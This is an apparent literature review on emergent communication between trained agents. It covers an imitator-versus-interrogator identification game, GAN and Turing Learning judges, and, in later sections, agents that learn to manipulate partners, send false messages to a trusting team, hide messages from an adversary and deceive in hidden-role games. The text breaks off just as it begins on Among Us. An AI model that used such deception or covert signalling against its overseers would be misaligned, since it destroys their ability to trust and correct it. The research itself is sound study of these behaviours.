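Two of the four configurations with questions came out as the mimicry argument suggests. In these, red had more hidden units than blue (8 against 4, or 16 against 8), so it could presumably write whatever blue wrote, and the agents pooled. In the other two, blue had the larger network. Theory alone doesn't predict the result there, because it depends on whether blue's extra units let it write something that red's network can't reproduce. The interrogator could separate the senders when blue had 8 units and red had 4, but not when blue had 16 and red had 8.

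### Why four hidden units exposed red

When blue had 8 units and red had 4, the interrogator settled on a fixed sequence for its question and blue on a fixed sequence for its answer, which red failed to reproduce reliably. According to Leni and colleagues, each training update affected responses that red had already learned, so its output remained unstable and the interrogator could tell it from blue's. They had expected the interrogator to randomise its questions. That would have been a sensible way to exploit the difference in size, since more questions require more learned answers and a smaller network should run out of capacity sooner.

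The training objective favours a single best string for every actor, which makes the fixed sequences less surprising. The updates to blue and the interrogator would lead them to fixed sequences in any configuration with stable values.

The interrogator sees one answer at a time, so it can't observe that a sender is unstable, only that an answer differs from the usual one. If blue always writes the string *s*, and red writes *s* in a fraction *r* of rounds, the interrogator's best possible accuracy is 1 − r/2. A red that copied *s* correctly 90% of the time would limit the interrogator to 55% accuracy, which looks a lot like pooling. If red copied it correctly 60% of the time, the limit would be 70%, and at 20% it would be 90%. The paper doesn't report how often red copied *s* correctly.

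Whether this counts as a signal by blue is debatable. One reason to call it a signal is that blue did something red could not, and the interrogator recognised blue by it. Blue's consistency also helped expose red. If blue had spread its answers over many strings, some of red's slips would have matched strings that blue also used.

The case against seems stronger, though. Blue's updates pushed it towards a constant answer anyway, so it didn't need to learn that constancy would set it apart. It would help to know whether blue also settled on one answer in the configurations that pooled, but the paper reports this only for the case that separated.

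The weakness that exposed red also differed from those in signalling theory. Spence's less able workers remain less able however long they have been in the market. Leni and colleagues attribute red's weakness to learning itself, and the agents kept learning throughout all their experiments. If the experimenters had frozen red's weights while it was reliably giving blue's answer, the interrogator could not have told the two apart. Smaller training steps might have had the same effect. The difference the interrogator detected looks more like red failing to keep a copied answer than like a message from blue.

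The explanation is also incomplete. If a network with 4 units can't keep its answers stable, then blue's answers should have been unstable when blue had 4 units and red had 8. With red's answers stable, the two senders would have been easy to tell apart, and blue would have gained from that. Yet the outcome was pooling. Leni and colleagues say this was expected, because red mimics blue and does not use its advantages, but a stable network would also have to reproduce the changes in blue's answers, at roughly the right frequencies.

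The asymmetry may arise because, when blue keeps sending the same string, the interrogator can learn a lasting rule that attributes that string to blue and everything else to red. If blue keeps changing its string, any such rule soon goes out of date. This is a guess that the published results can't confirm.

It is also uncertain whether the trouble lay in red's writing. The paper gives a single number of hidden units for each agent's "encoder/decoder", and critics have encoders too. If red's critic was also limited to 4 units, it may have poorly estimated which symbols would earn a blue label, and red's actor may have accurately followed those estimates.

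### Why a larger network did not help blue

The size of red's network probably explains why the interrogator told the senders apart in only one of the two configurations that gave blue the larger network. The size of blue's lead can't explain it, because blue had twice as many hidden units as red in both. If the question never changes, red has only one string of at most eight symbols to learn. Eight hidden units were apparently enough for that, so giving blue more makes no difference. Leni and colleagues say they could not detect any case with larger networks in which the interrogator told the senders apart.

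To benefit from having 16 units, blue would have to give answers that are difficult for a network with 8, such as a different answer to each of many questions. The interrogator would have to ask those questions and remember which answer belongs to each. Neither has much reason to start, because the interrogator gains nothing from a new question until blue has a recognisable answer to it, and blue gains nothing from a new answer until the interrogator recognises it. Red's critic also receives every answer that works.

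The interrogator may also have been a bottleneck. Leni and colleagues never gave it more than 8 hidden units, so when a sender had 16, the interrogator may have been too small to detect some differences between the senders' answers.

The results also can't show that questioning helped, even in the configuration that separated. A question that never changes gives the senders no more to respond to than an empty one. An obvious control would run 8 units against 4 with questions turned off. Leni and colleagues varied network size only with questions on and length limits only with questions off, so no two configurations in the table differ only in questioning.

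### What would settle the reading

The paper appeared at the 2018 workshop on emergent communication at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. According to its call for papers, EMECOM (2018), the workshop asked for abstracts of two to four pages, which is why the paper is short, and acceptance did not count as archival publication. The conference's programme page, NeurIPS's *Spotlight Talks I* (2018), lists Juan Leni among the speakers. Leni and colleagues describe the work as an initial set of experiments.

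The paper reports each outcome as a single word in a table, with no accuracies and no threshold above which an outcome counts as separating. It also omits the number of runs per configuration, the number of rounds per run, the size of the alphabet, the length limit on questions, and all the strings that the agents wrote. Networks this small can reach different results from different starting weights, so if each configuration was run only once, the outcomes would depend a lot on chance.

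*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that messages change the behaviour of the agent that receives them. Lowe and colleagues found a case in which agents signalled even though none listened.

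The researchers trained pairs of agents on games in which both choose an action at the same time and a table gives the payoffs. The program drew a new table each round, and the agents could exchange symbols before acting. To measure signalling, they used the mutual information between an agent's message and its next action, which is zero if the message carries no information about the action. In the smallest games, with two actions each, mutual information averaged 0.202, against 0.001 for random messages, so the agents appeared to be signalling their next actions.

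The researchers then scrambled the messages during training, so that each agent received a random symbol instead of the one its partner had sent. The measure hardly changed, at 0.198, although the messages were now useless. Even when the researchers did not train the message output, the measure was 0.171. It fell to 0.028 only when separate networks produced the messages and the actions. In the original design, both outputs used the same internal layers, which had learned to sort situations by the best action, so messages matched actions as a by-product. The agents also hardly listened to each other. Changing the message had practically no effect on the other agent's choice in 89% of test games with two actions and 99.9% of those with eight.

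The mimic game is safer in one way, because the interrogator can judge only by the anonymous answers. An accuracy well above 50% therefore shows that the answers differ by type and that the interrogator responds to the difference. Lowe and colleagues likewise accept task success as an adequate measure in games where agents only exchange signals.

This result does not show that the difference helped the sender, or that reward produced it. A network's size could leave traces in its answers, just as shared layers did in the messages of Lowe and colleagues' agents. A test like their scrambling test would train blue and red on random verdicts while the discriminator continues to learn the true senders. If the discriminator can still tell a sender with 4 units from one with 8, the difference in their answers is not a learned signal.

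Pooling is harder to interpret, because several different situations leave the interrogator near 50%. Saving the answers would help considerably to distinguish these situations, especially if the experimenters later trained a new, larger classifier on the saved answers.

| Situation | Senders' string frequencies | Accuracy of a new, larger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Red has learned to write like blue | match after training, with red's changes following blue's | about 50% |
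| Blue never developed a recognisable answer | match throughout, spread over many strings | about 50% |
| The interrogator is too weak | differ | well above 50% |
| The agents are chasing each other | differ at any one time, but may match on average | above 50% on a short stretch of rounds, lower on a long one |

The chase could plausibly happen with networks of this kind. In versions of their games with fixed payoffs and pure conflict, Lowe and colleagues saw agents cycle between actions without communicating.

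Even matching frequencies would not prove that red copied blue. The two critics have the same target, so both senders could arrive at the same string by following the interrogator's verdicts, without either learning from the other's answers. Training red's critic only on red's own answers would test this. If the agents still pooled as quickly, red had not been learning from blue's answers.

Two interventions would do much to explain how the interrogator exposed the red agent with 4 units. Freezing red's weights would show whether the separation depends on continued training, and changing the question would show whether the senders respond to it at all. Lowe and colleagues recommend this second kind of intervention, changing a message and observing what follows. But they warn that blanking out messages after training can mislead, because neural networks may fail on unfamiliar input even if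 the messages carried no useful information. The replacement question should therefore be one the agents saw in training.

Lowe and colleagues averaged most of their results over 10 random starts and played 1,000 test games with each. This would take little compute for networks with 4 to 16 hidden units.

### Repetitions and extensions

No one appears to have published a replication or direct extension of the experiment. This is a little odd, since researchers in the field had called for such work. The EMECOM call said that most studies looked at fully cooperative agents, although cases where agents' interests differ are harder and more realistic. Peters and colleagues suggest in their survey that partly competitive settings may be vital for robust communication, for instance because agents could learn there to lie and to detect lies. Leni and colleagues planned to continue with agents pre-trained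 on a language such as English, which would have allowed real questions and answers.

*On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication* (2023) studies imitation without a conflict of interest. Several expert senders each develop a code with their own partner, and a new GRU network then learns to imitate all of them at once. The paper tests whether imitation favours compositional codes, in which the parts of a message stand for parts of its meaning. There is no interrogator, and no agent loses when the imitation is good. The imitator's task is also easier than red's, because it learns either from the expert's symbols directly or from a reward for each correct symbol, whereas red gets one verdict on a whole answer. The method could still be useful for the mimic game, because it would measure how hard blue's answers are for a network of red's size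 to copy when the correct symbols are available. If a network with 4 units easily learned blue's fixed answer under those conditions and kept it, then red's failure came from the way it had to learn.

In May 2026, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues published *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, which defines a test closer to the mimic game. An agent, B, questions an unknown party that is either another copy of B or a different agent, A, instructed to imitate B. A passes if B can identify the other party at most slightly better than by guessing. The researchers say that nobody had previously considered a Turing test between arbitrary interactive agents, and they do not cite Leni and colleagues. A's role is similar to red's, the second copy of B's to blue's, and B's to the interrogator's. B already knows from its own case how its copy behaves, whereas the interrogator in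 the mimic game has to learn how blue behaves from the record while blue is still changing.

The language models in the 2026 test are already trained and do not learn from the game. Mitropolsky and colleagues suggest using the test as a training objective, so that models improve through repeated cycles of imitation and detection, and call this perhaps the most tantalising direction for future work. Agents in the mimic game already learned this way in 2018, with a few hundred recurrent weights in place of a language model.

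## Experiments in which the interrogator learns what to ask

A questioning interrogator succeeded in only one configuration of the mimic game, where it had settled on a fixed question. Roboticists at the University of Sheffield studied more directly how much an interrogator gains by choosing its questions well. They had imitators and interrogators improve by competing with each other. Their method is closely related to the GAN, but a GAN's judge can't ask questions.

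### A judge that only watches

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compare the two networks in a GAN to counterfeiters and police. The generator turns random numbers into samples, such as pictures of handwritten digits. The judge sees a sample *x* and gives J(x), its estimate of the probability that *x* is genuine. Training the judge raises the sum

average of log J(x) over genuine samples + average of log(1 − J(x)) over generated samples

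and training the generator lowers it. If *x* has frequency p(x) among genuine samples and g(x) among generated ones, the judge's best estimate is p(x) / (p(x) + g(x)). This is the same use of Bayes' rule as b / (b + r) for blue and red. When the generator reproduces the data exactly, the best estimate is ½ for every sample, and the judge can only guess.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the game's only optimum, and that training reaches it if both networks have enough capacity, the judge finds its best response at every step, and the generator's output changes gradually enough. The convergence proof requires the genuine samples to stay the same throughout, so it does not apply to the mimic game.

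Text proved harder to fake than pictures, and Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) gave two reasons in *SeqGAN*. A word, like a symbol in the mimic game, can't be changed by a small amount. The judge also scores only finished texts, so the generator gets no signal about which word lowered the score. They therefore treated the judge's score as a reward. To value an unfinished text, the generator completed it several times and the program averaged the judge's scores. If four completions scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, its value was 0.5. The critics in the mimic game estimate a similar value from past rounds, without trial completions.

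Yu and colleagues asked 70 experts on Chinese poetry to judge whether a person or a machine wrote each of 60 poems. The experts attributed to people 60% of the real poems, 54% of SeqGAN's poems, and 42% of the poems by a network trained only to predict the next character. At those rates, they would have been right about 53% of the time on an equal mix of real and SeqGAN poems.

The advantage did not last. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) found that ordinary next-word prediction reliably beat GANs for text when they were compared on both quality and variety. Making the ordinary models favor their most probable words more strongly was enough. Adversarial training of text generators is now mostly of historical interest, but the work on judges is still useful here.

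Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, trained a judge to tell human email replies from those of a fixed model built like Gmail's Smart Reply. The judge was right 62.5% of the time, so by the formula for the best accuracy, the total variation distance between the two sources was at least 0.25. The judge had learned to detect known weaknesses of the model, the lengths of its replies and its frequent use of stock phrases like "Thank you". But it relied too heavily on length, favouring long replies even when they were incoherent. Kannan and Vinyals had no evidence that a model that fooled the judge more often would also seem better to people.

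A low score is also hard to interpret, because it can come from a good imitator or a poor judge. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017) proposes testing the judge on cases where the correct score is known. No judge should do better than chance when the "genuine" and "fake" dialogues are both human, and a perfect judge should catch every fake when the fakes are random utterances. The same test would have helped interpret the pooling results in the mimic game, for which a weak interrogator is one possible explanation.

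### Imitators and judges that evolve

The Sheffield method, Turing Learning, replaces the two networks with two populations of small programs, imitators and judges. *Turing learning* (Li, Gauci and Groß, 2016) describes the basic form, in which the judges only watch. In each generation, 50 parents in each population produce 50 offspring by recombination and random mutation. Every judge assesses every imitator and samples from the genuine system. Imitators score by fooling judges, and judges score by labelling samples correctly. The best 50 of the 100 programs in each population become the next parents. Evolution needs no gradients, so the method can handle discrete choices.

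Li and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that gather into a cluster. Each robot sets its two wheel speeds according to whether it sees another robot, so its behaviour depends on four numbers. One robot in a group of eleven used an imitator's estimates of these numbers, and the judges received each robot's speed and rate of turning over ten seconds. Over 30 runs of 1,000 generations each, the best imitators' average error was between 0.01 and 0.07 for each number, on a scale from −1 to 1.

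A standard method that minimises the squared difference between imitation and original did much worse. The genuine robot's left wheel runs at −0.7 when the robot sees nothing, which is 91.2% of the time, and at 1.0 when it sees another robot. The standard method gave about −0.54 in both situations, close to the weighted average of −0.55. That is a good compromise if you don't know what the robot is seeing, but no genuine robot drives that way, so a judge can learn to reject the imitation even though it is close to the original on average.

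The judges were less accurate on unfamiliar imitators. When Li and colleagues tested them on 14,641 sets of wheel speeds, the judges with the best scores in their own generation were right only 62% to 80% of the time for most of the run, although the populations eventually included judges that were right more than 95% of the time. Late in a run the imitators are all alike, so selection favours judges that specialise in them. An interrogator's accuracy against the red it trained with may poorly predict its accuracy against a different one.

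### A judge that steers

The interactive form is older than GANs. In the 2013 paper *A Coevolutionary Approach to Learn Animal Behavior Through Controlled Interaction*, Li, Gauci and Groß let the judges control the light while they watched a simulated animal. Four parameters determined the animal's behaviour, and two of them showed only after the light had switched repeatedly between dark and bright. The imitators learned all four when the judges controlled the light, but missed those two when it changed at random.

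However, the animal was deterministic, so a fixed pattern of flashes could have been enough to distinguish it from its imitators. In *Generalizing GANs*, Groß, Gu and colleagues (2017) designed two tasks in which a fixed pattern would probably fail. They again used 50 parents and 50 offspring each for the imitators and the judges, and ran each setup 20 times for 1,000 generations. In every generation, each judge assessed all 100 imitators once and the genuine agent 100 times.

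The agent in the first task has four states and moves at a different speed in each. At every step it receives a low or a high stimulus, which affects its state as follows.

| State | Speed | Can advance under | Falls back under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | given | high | – |
| 2 | 0.2 | low | high |
| 3 | 0.4 | high | low |
| 4 | 0.6 | – | high |

At each step, the agent has a 0.1 chance of advancing under the right stimulus and is certain to fall back under the wrong one. The stimulus that brings the agent into a state also makes it fall back at the next step, unless the judge switches immediately. A judge that wants to see all four speeds can hold the stimulus high until the agent speeds up, then low until it speeds up again, then high, then low. This takes an average of 30 of the 100 steps in a trial, but the moments for switching are random, so no schedule fixed in advance can match them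 reliably.

The imitators were given the agent's structure and had to find five numbers: the two probabilities and the speeds in states 2 to 4. In the interactive setup, the judge was a network with five hidden units that read the agent's speed and chose the next stimulus. In the two passive setups, the program switched the stimulus at random with probability 0.1 per step, so an agent that had just reached state 2 fell back nine times in ten.

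Only the interactive setup recovered all five numbers well. One of the passive setups also showed the judge the current stimulus, so being unable to see it doesn't fully explain why the passive judges did worse. But Groß and colleagues tried only one rate of random switching, and a different rate might have shown the higher states more often.

The second task concerned a simulated wheeled robot, 7.4 cm across, that has eight infrared sensors but no information about their positions. Each imitator was a guess at the sensor layout, made up of 16 numbers giving each sensor's direction and distance from the robot's centre. The judge read the sensors for ten seconds in an arena with nine movable obstacles and had to decide whether the readings came from the true layout. In the interactive setup, the judge also controlled the wheel speeds, while in the passive setups they changed at random.

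Again, only the interactive setup recovered the directions well, and none of the setups gave accurate distances. In a typical trial, the judge turned the robot clockwise so that an obstacle passed one sensor after another, then drove forward and pushed the obstacle, which activated the two front sensors. These movements test the layout, because a wrong layout would produce readings in the wrong order.

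### What the replay test isolates

Steering could help the judge for two reasons. The judge may have learned a set of movements that is informative wherever the robot is, or it may benefit from reacting to the sensor readings. The passive setups can't distinguish these explanations, because their random movements are neither well chosen nor responsive to the readings.

Groß and colleagues took the best judge from each of the 20 runs and gave it 50 trials with the true layout and 50 with the best imitation from the same run. When the judges controlled the steering, they were right in 69.45% of the 2,000 trials. The experimenters then repeated the trials with the recorded movements, ignoring the judges' steering, and accuracy fell to 58.60%. The distinguishing advantage dropped from 0.19 to 0.09, so a little over half of it depended on steering in response to the readings.

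This drop probably overstates the value of reacting. The judges had trained only on movements they controlled, so part of the drop may come from unfamiliar input, a problem Lowe and colleagues warned about with blanked-out messages. Training new judges on replayed movements would show how large that part is.

The interrogator in the mimic game sees no answer before it asks, so it could not have reacted in this way even if it had learned to vary its questions. A follow-up question requires several exchanges with the same sender, which some later experiments with language models allow.

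Live questioning is also slow, because a judge that steers cannot use recordings. At ten seconds a trial, the genuine robot's 10,000 trials per generation would take about 28 hours on a physical machine, and a full run would take more than three years. In *Turing Learning with Hybrid Discriminators*, Gu, Li and Groß (2020) reduced the amount of genuine data needed by alternating between steering and passive judges in a simpler simulated task, where a robot calibrates a distance sensor. The hybrid needed 0.140 hours of data per generation, compared with 0.278 for steering judges alone. Gu (2021) reports in a doctoral thesis, *Turing Learning*, that this saving did not reduce accuracy.

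### An original that does not try to be recognised

The evidence for adaptive questioning is fairly good in these tasks, but they leave out most of what makes the mimic game difficult. One NIPS reviewer of *Generalizing GANs* (2017) called them toy problems and the work preliminary. For an identification game, the more serious limitation is that nothing plays the part of blue. The genuine agent gains nothing when a judge recognises it, and it stays the same for all 1,000 generations, so it can't respond when an imitator catches up. These experiments therefore can't show whether an agent rewarded for being recognised would find a signal that its imitator can't copy.

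The imitators also have fewer options than red. They start with the right structure and have only 5 or 16 numbers to find, which determine their response to every stimulus. They do best by becoming accurate copies, whereas red only needs convincing answers to the questions the interrogator asks.

These experiments don't use language either. A stimulus or a turn of the wheels has a physical effect on the agent from the start, so a judge can discover a useful probe without any cooperation. But in the mimic game, a new question is useless until a sender has a distinctive answer to it, so an interrogator that is good at finding revealing stimuli might still fail to develop revealing questions.

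### Two ways in which paired training stalls

When two populations learn only by competing, a high score means success against current opponents, not overall quality. *Caring versus Sharing* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2003) describes two problems that can result.

In cycling, a population loses old skills that its current opponents don't test, and later has to rediscover them. Cartlidge and Bullock saw this in a game where one population of strings of zeros and ones evolved to match another, which evolved to avoid a match. The matching strings gained ones, their opponents gained zeros in response, the matching strings then gained zeros too, and so on. Red and the interrogator can chase each other in the same way. Groß and colleagues mention a remedy called a hall of fame, an archive of promising earlier solutions that preserves old skills.

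Disengagement occurs when one side wins every contest. All its members then have a perfect score and all their opponents have zero, so selection can't favour any member over another on the same side, and both populations drift. Cartlidge and Bullock demonstrated this with two populations of 25 strings, each with 100 digits, in which the string with more ones wins. They gave one side an advantage by making 75% of its mutations produce a one, compared with 50% for the other side. In a typical run, the favoured side began to win every contest, and both sides then lost much of their earlier progress. One such period lasted from about generation 250 to 500. The populations stayed engaged when the experimenters rewarded strings most for winning three quarters as often as the favoured side's best member, so that its opponents still won sometimes.

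GANs have a similar problem early in training, when the judge confidently rejects everything and the generator gets almost no guidance. Goodfellow and colleagues recommend changing the generator's objective to raising log J(x) for its own samples, which gives a stronger signal at that stage. Letting the judge fall behind the generator is also harmful. When Yu and colleagues updated SeqGAN's generator many times for each update of the judge, the generator improved quickly at first, but then the outdated judge began to mislead it.

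Red could face disengagement if it learned only from its own answers. An interrogator that rejected all of them would drive every value in red's critic towards zero, leaving red's actor no differences in value to learn from. The public record offers some protection because it includes blue's successful answers, but it protects less against cycling if the agents train only on the latest rounds. Mixing older rounds into the training data would be the nearest equivalent of a hall of fame.

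## Other experiments in which trained agents hide a role or mislead

The genuine robots in the Sheffield experiments neither gained nor lost from the verdict. Other researchers have trained agents whose interests do conflict, and one group could set exactly how much those interests conflicted.

### Bargaining with meaningless symbols

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) describes two agents dividing a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent's values for the items are hidden from the other. The agents take turns proposing a split until one accepts the other's latest offer, and if they run out of turns, neither earns anything. In some versions they see each other's proposals, which are binding if accepted. In others they can only exchange strings of symbols, which are non-binding "cheap talk".

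Selfish agents, which earn only the value of their own items, did not benefit from the symbols. They reached 75% of the highest possible joint reward with symbols and 77% with no channel, and most of their messages repeated a single symbol. When they could also see each other's proposals, they reached 87%. Agents that shared the sum of both rewards reached 99% with symbols alone. A separate network trained to read these agents' messages correctly identified the second agent's hidden values 81% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With selfish agents, it was right 21% of the time for one and 25% for the other. Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge.

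Another experiment tested whether an agent benefits from knowing who it is bargaining with. One agent bargained with a community of ten, some selfish and some sharing, and in half of the runs each member carried a name tag. When proposals were visible and the community had only one sharing member, a selfish agent that moved first earned 81% of its maximum against the sharing member without tags and 96% with them. An agent that others can exploit would therefore benefit from hiding its type. These agents could not do so because the program supplied the tags.

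### Conflict measured in degrees

Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, doubted that cooperation was necessary for communication to emerge, and built a game in which they could gradually increase the conflict between the agents. The program draws a random point on a circle as the sender's target. The receiver's target lies *b* degrees further around the circle. The sender sees its own target and sends one symbol, and the receiver, which sees neither target, picks a point. Each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target.

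The agents want the same thing at *b* = 0, while at *b* = 180 every degree one gains is a degree the other loses. If the receiver learns nothing from the symbol, it can only guess, and each agent loses 90 degrees on average. If it picks a point on the shorter arc between the two targets, the agents' losses add up to *b*, the lowest possible total. So the agents can gain from communicating at any *b* below 180, but the possible gain shrinks as *b* grows.

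Noukhovitch and colleagues trained pairs of agents at seven values of *b*, searched 100 combinations of training settings for each, and averaged over five random starts. The lowest total loss they found rose roughly in proportion to *b*. Selfish agents communicated when their interests partly agreed. When *b* was about 120 degrees or more, the symbols carried negligible, erratic amounts of information.

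The equilibrium behind Crawford and Sobel's result that less agreement means vaguer messages does not carry over to a circle. This finding looks like their result, and Noukhovitch and colleagues present it that way, but the equilibrium needs intervals that keep getting longer. On a circle the last interval borders the first, so no informative code with a predictable receiver is stable for any *b* above zero. The agents must therefore have been communicating out of equilibrium, which fits a remark in the paper that they generally never settled on one policy, although their losses stayed low. The mimic game also has no informative equilibrium when sending messages carries no penalty and red can copy all of them, so there too an experiment could find the interrogator doing better than chance for a long time.

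### Communication and manipulation

In another version of the same game, the sender sent a number instead of a symbol, drawn from a bell curve whose centre and spread it had learned to choose. Total losses were lower than with symbols, even under strong conflict, but the result was worse for the sender than the total suggested. When *b* was 120 or 150 degrees, the receiver used the sender's messages to hit its own target almost exactly, while the sender lost nearly *b* degrees, more than the 90 it would have lost if the receiver had ignored the messages.

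Noukhovitch and colleagues call it manipulation when either the sender or the receiver exploits the other. They reserve the word "communication" for cases where both agents do better than they would without any information, a distinction they take from the biology of animal signals.

The joint score can't separate the two, as the possible outcomes at *b* = 120 show.

| Outcome at *b* = 120 | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss | Sum | Sum of squares |
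|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver guesses | 90 | 90 | 180 | 16,200 |
| Receiver hits its own target | 0 | 120 | 120 | 14,400 |
| Receiver picks the halfway point | 60 | 60 | 120 | 7,200 |

They recommend choosing training settings by the sum of squares, which favours an even split. But this is only a rough guide, since at 120 degrees it ranks exploitation above guessing. Comparing each agent's own loss with 90 is safer.

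In an appendix, Noukhovitch and colleagues had the sender learn the logarithm of the spread instead of the spread itself. This small technical change removed most of the manipulation and made the losses much more even. The first sender had probably been learning badly, so the results don't show that numbers invite manipulation and symbols don't. Poor learning may also explain the unstable answers that gave away the red agent with four hidden units.

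The distinction applies to the mimic game, where an uninformed interrogator scores 1 point per round. If blue and red write different answers, the interrogator scores 2 and blue gets its full point, so blue and the interrogator are communicating. Red scores 0, less than it would get from an uninformed interrogator that sometimes says "blue", so in these terms the interrogator is manipulating red.

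When red's copying leads to pooling, the interrogator scores 1, the same as it would with no messages. Red has removed information without adding any that does harm, so no agent is manipulating another. Red would be manipulating the interrogator only while accuracy stayed below 50%, which happens briefly when the two keep adapting to each other.

### Learning to say nothing

Noukhovitch and colleagues then re-ran the bargaining game. They spent several weeks on it with help from the original team but could not reproduce the result for selfish agents with symbols. In their version, the agent that moved first took nearly everything, whether or not the agents could send symbols.

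To find out why, they made talking as easy as possible by letting each agent attach its actual proposal to its message and choose which parts to blank out. The second agent tended to reveal its proposals, while the first blanked out everything. The first agent had nothing to gain from exchanging information, because visible proposals led to a more even split.

They then changed the rule for ending a negotiation so that a deal counted only if the agents made matching proposals. Under this rule, both agents did badly without a channel and better when they could exchange symbols, although their rewards fluctuated. So the earlier failure came at least partly from a game in which one side was better off silent, and selfishness alone does not prevent agents from developing a code.

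The first agent's blanks are a clear example of learned concealment, because the experimenters knew exactly what it could have revealed. Blanks would not help red, because an interrogator that received an empty answer from one sender and ABB from the other would soon learn to tell them apart.

### A false report to a team that trusts it

An agent can also learn to send false information if its listeners already act on what they hear. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) first trained a cooperative team to move around a grid and share what each member observed. In two of the three tasks, six agents had to visit every free cell in an area, and each earned a reward for entering cells that nobody had visited. In the third, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without getting in each other's way.

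They then replaced one member with an agent that valued only its own reward, and trained it while the rest of the team stayed fixed. They tried this both with and without letting this agent send messages. Finally, they let the team resume training. The table gives the average returns.

| Task | Agent | Newcomer cannot send | Newcomer can send | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit all cells | newcomer | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
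| | team member | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Visit cells in one half | newcomer | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| | team member | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Reach own goal | newcomer | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |
| | team member | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

Messages more than doubled the newcomer's return in every task, and more than tripled it in one. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to turn the team's messages back into maps of what the sender had observed. It recovered accurate maps from team members' messages but false ones from the newcomer's. The team members' own estimates of which cells had been visited also became wrong, which suggests that the newcomer was not just using a different code. In another test, where the agents did not compete for the same cells, messages gave the newcomer no advantage.

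The newcomer had an advantage because its listeners had learned to believe such messages from honest partners and could no longer learn. The training method also helped, since it worked backwards through the listeners' networks to calculate how a small change in a message would alter their actions. Noukhovitch and colleagues had rejected a method of that kind for their sender as an unfair advantage. Once the team could learn again, it recovered, and the newcomer ended up earning less than it had when it sent nothing. Blumenkamp and Prorok left the case where both sides keep learning to future work.

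Yu, Mu and Goodman (2022), in *Emergent Covert Signaling in Adversarial Reference Games*, trained a speaker to describe things to a listener without informing an adversary. This worked when the pair had extra training time or shared knowledge that the adversary lacked, and the resulting codes used fewer messages, each with more meanings. As in the encryption experiments, the agents hid what a message was about, not who was speaking.

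Copying a signal that listeners already trust can also benefit both sides. In *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, Cope and McBurney (2024) had two agents search a grid for resources that they could collect only by standing on the same square together. The resources sometimes gave off signals, and in some versions the agents could give off the same ones. Listeners learn to approach a signal that marks a resource, so an agent that has found one can summon its partner by imitating the signal.

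With reinforcement learning, agents that could make only the resources' signals improved earliest, but ended with an average reward of 8.5. Agents that shared one signal with the resources and also had signals of their own ended at 11.9. They used the shared signal more as their rewards first rose, and less once the rewards levelled off. Cope and McBurney suggest that the best play eventually requires distinguishing a partner's signal from a resource's. Blue is in a similar position, because a code shared with another source helps a sender get started, but the sender later gains from having signals of its own.

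### Hidden roles without a common language

In hidden-role games, also called social deduction games, a few players secretly work against the rest and have to pass for ordinary players. Werewolf and Mafia are examples. Red has the same task, but in a game with fewer players. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) notes that most earlier work with deep reinforcement learning did not let players exchange messages.

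*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) describes a game with soldiers on three teams. Four blue soldiers know where a general is and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier has to find the general and shoot him. One green soldier only harvests trees. Red can see everybody's team, while the others know only their own. Nobody can speak, so the soldiers have to judge each other by how they move and whom they shoot.

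Half of the runs gave red a bonus for misleading others. The bonus is −log ρ, where ρ is the factor by which an observer should multiply its belief in red's true role after seeing the action. Suppose an observer thinks red and blue equally likely. If red soldiers would take an action 60% of the time and blue soldiers 20%, the average is 40%, so ρ is 60/40, or 1.5, and red loses 0.41. If red soldiers would take it 10% of the time and blue soldiers 30%, ρ is 0.5 and red gains 0.69. To compute the bonus, each agent learned to predict what the others would expect of it.

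At the end of training, blue gave players' true roles an average probability of 0.617 against reds with the bonus and 0.707 against reds without it. Guessing only from the number of soldiers on each team would give 0.659. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that deceptive reds left blue worse informed than if it had seen nothing. The evidence is thin, because there were only four runs of each kind and the margin of error on the 0.617 figure is 0.08. Red's average score improved from −8.71 to −7.21, where −10 means blue always rescues the general.

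Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. Green learned to deceive even though it never received a bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red was posing as green, so green had to stop looking green to avoid being shot. This explanation works best for the runs in which red had the bonus. If it is right, green was doing what blue should do in the mimic game when red starts to copy blue.

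In *RLupus*, Brandizzi, Grossi and Iocchi (2021) had agents play Werewolf. The werewolves know every player's role and kill a villager each night, and by day all the players vote on whom to execute. Before voting, the players could exchange symbols that had no preset meaning. Only the villagers learned, while the werewolves followed fixed rules, such as voting for a random villager.

In games of nine players, the villagers won 4% of the time without signals, 19% with a single yes-or-no signal and 45% with nine such signals. With 21 players, the corresponding figures were 42%, 25% and 98%. Brandizzi and colleagues attribute the drop with one signal to villagers getting stuck in a poor strategy during training.

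They attributed the villagers' success to better coordination. Yet the share of players voting for the same target stayed at about 47% in the nine-player games, so the votes must have fallen on werewolves more often. The signals may have worked like a password that a werewolf following fixed rules could never learn, but nobody analysed them, so this is only a guess. The werewolves' voting habits could also expose them. When werewolves took revenge on villagers who had voted against them, the villagers won 12% of nine-player games without signals and 40% with a single yes-or-no signal.

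### Language models in Among Us

Language models already know English, so they can accuse and deny from the first game. Several groups have used *Among Us*, a video game in which crewmates do chores while one or more impostors kill them. When someone finds a body, the survivors talk and then vote to eject a suspect.

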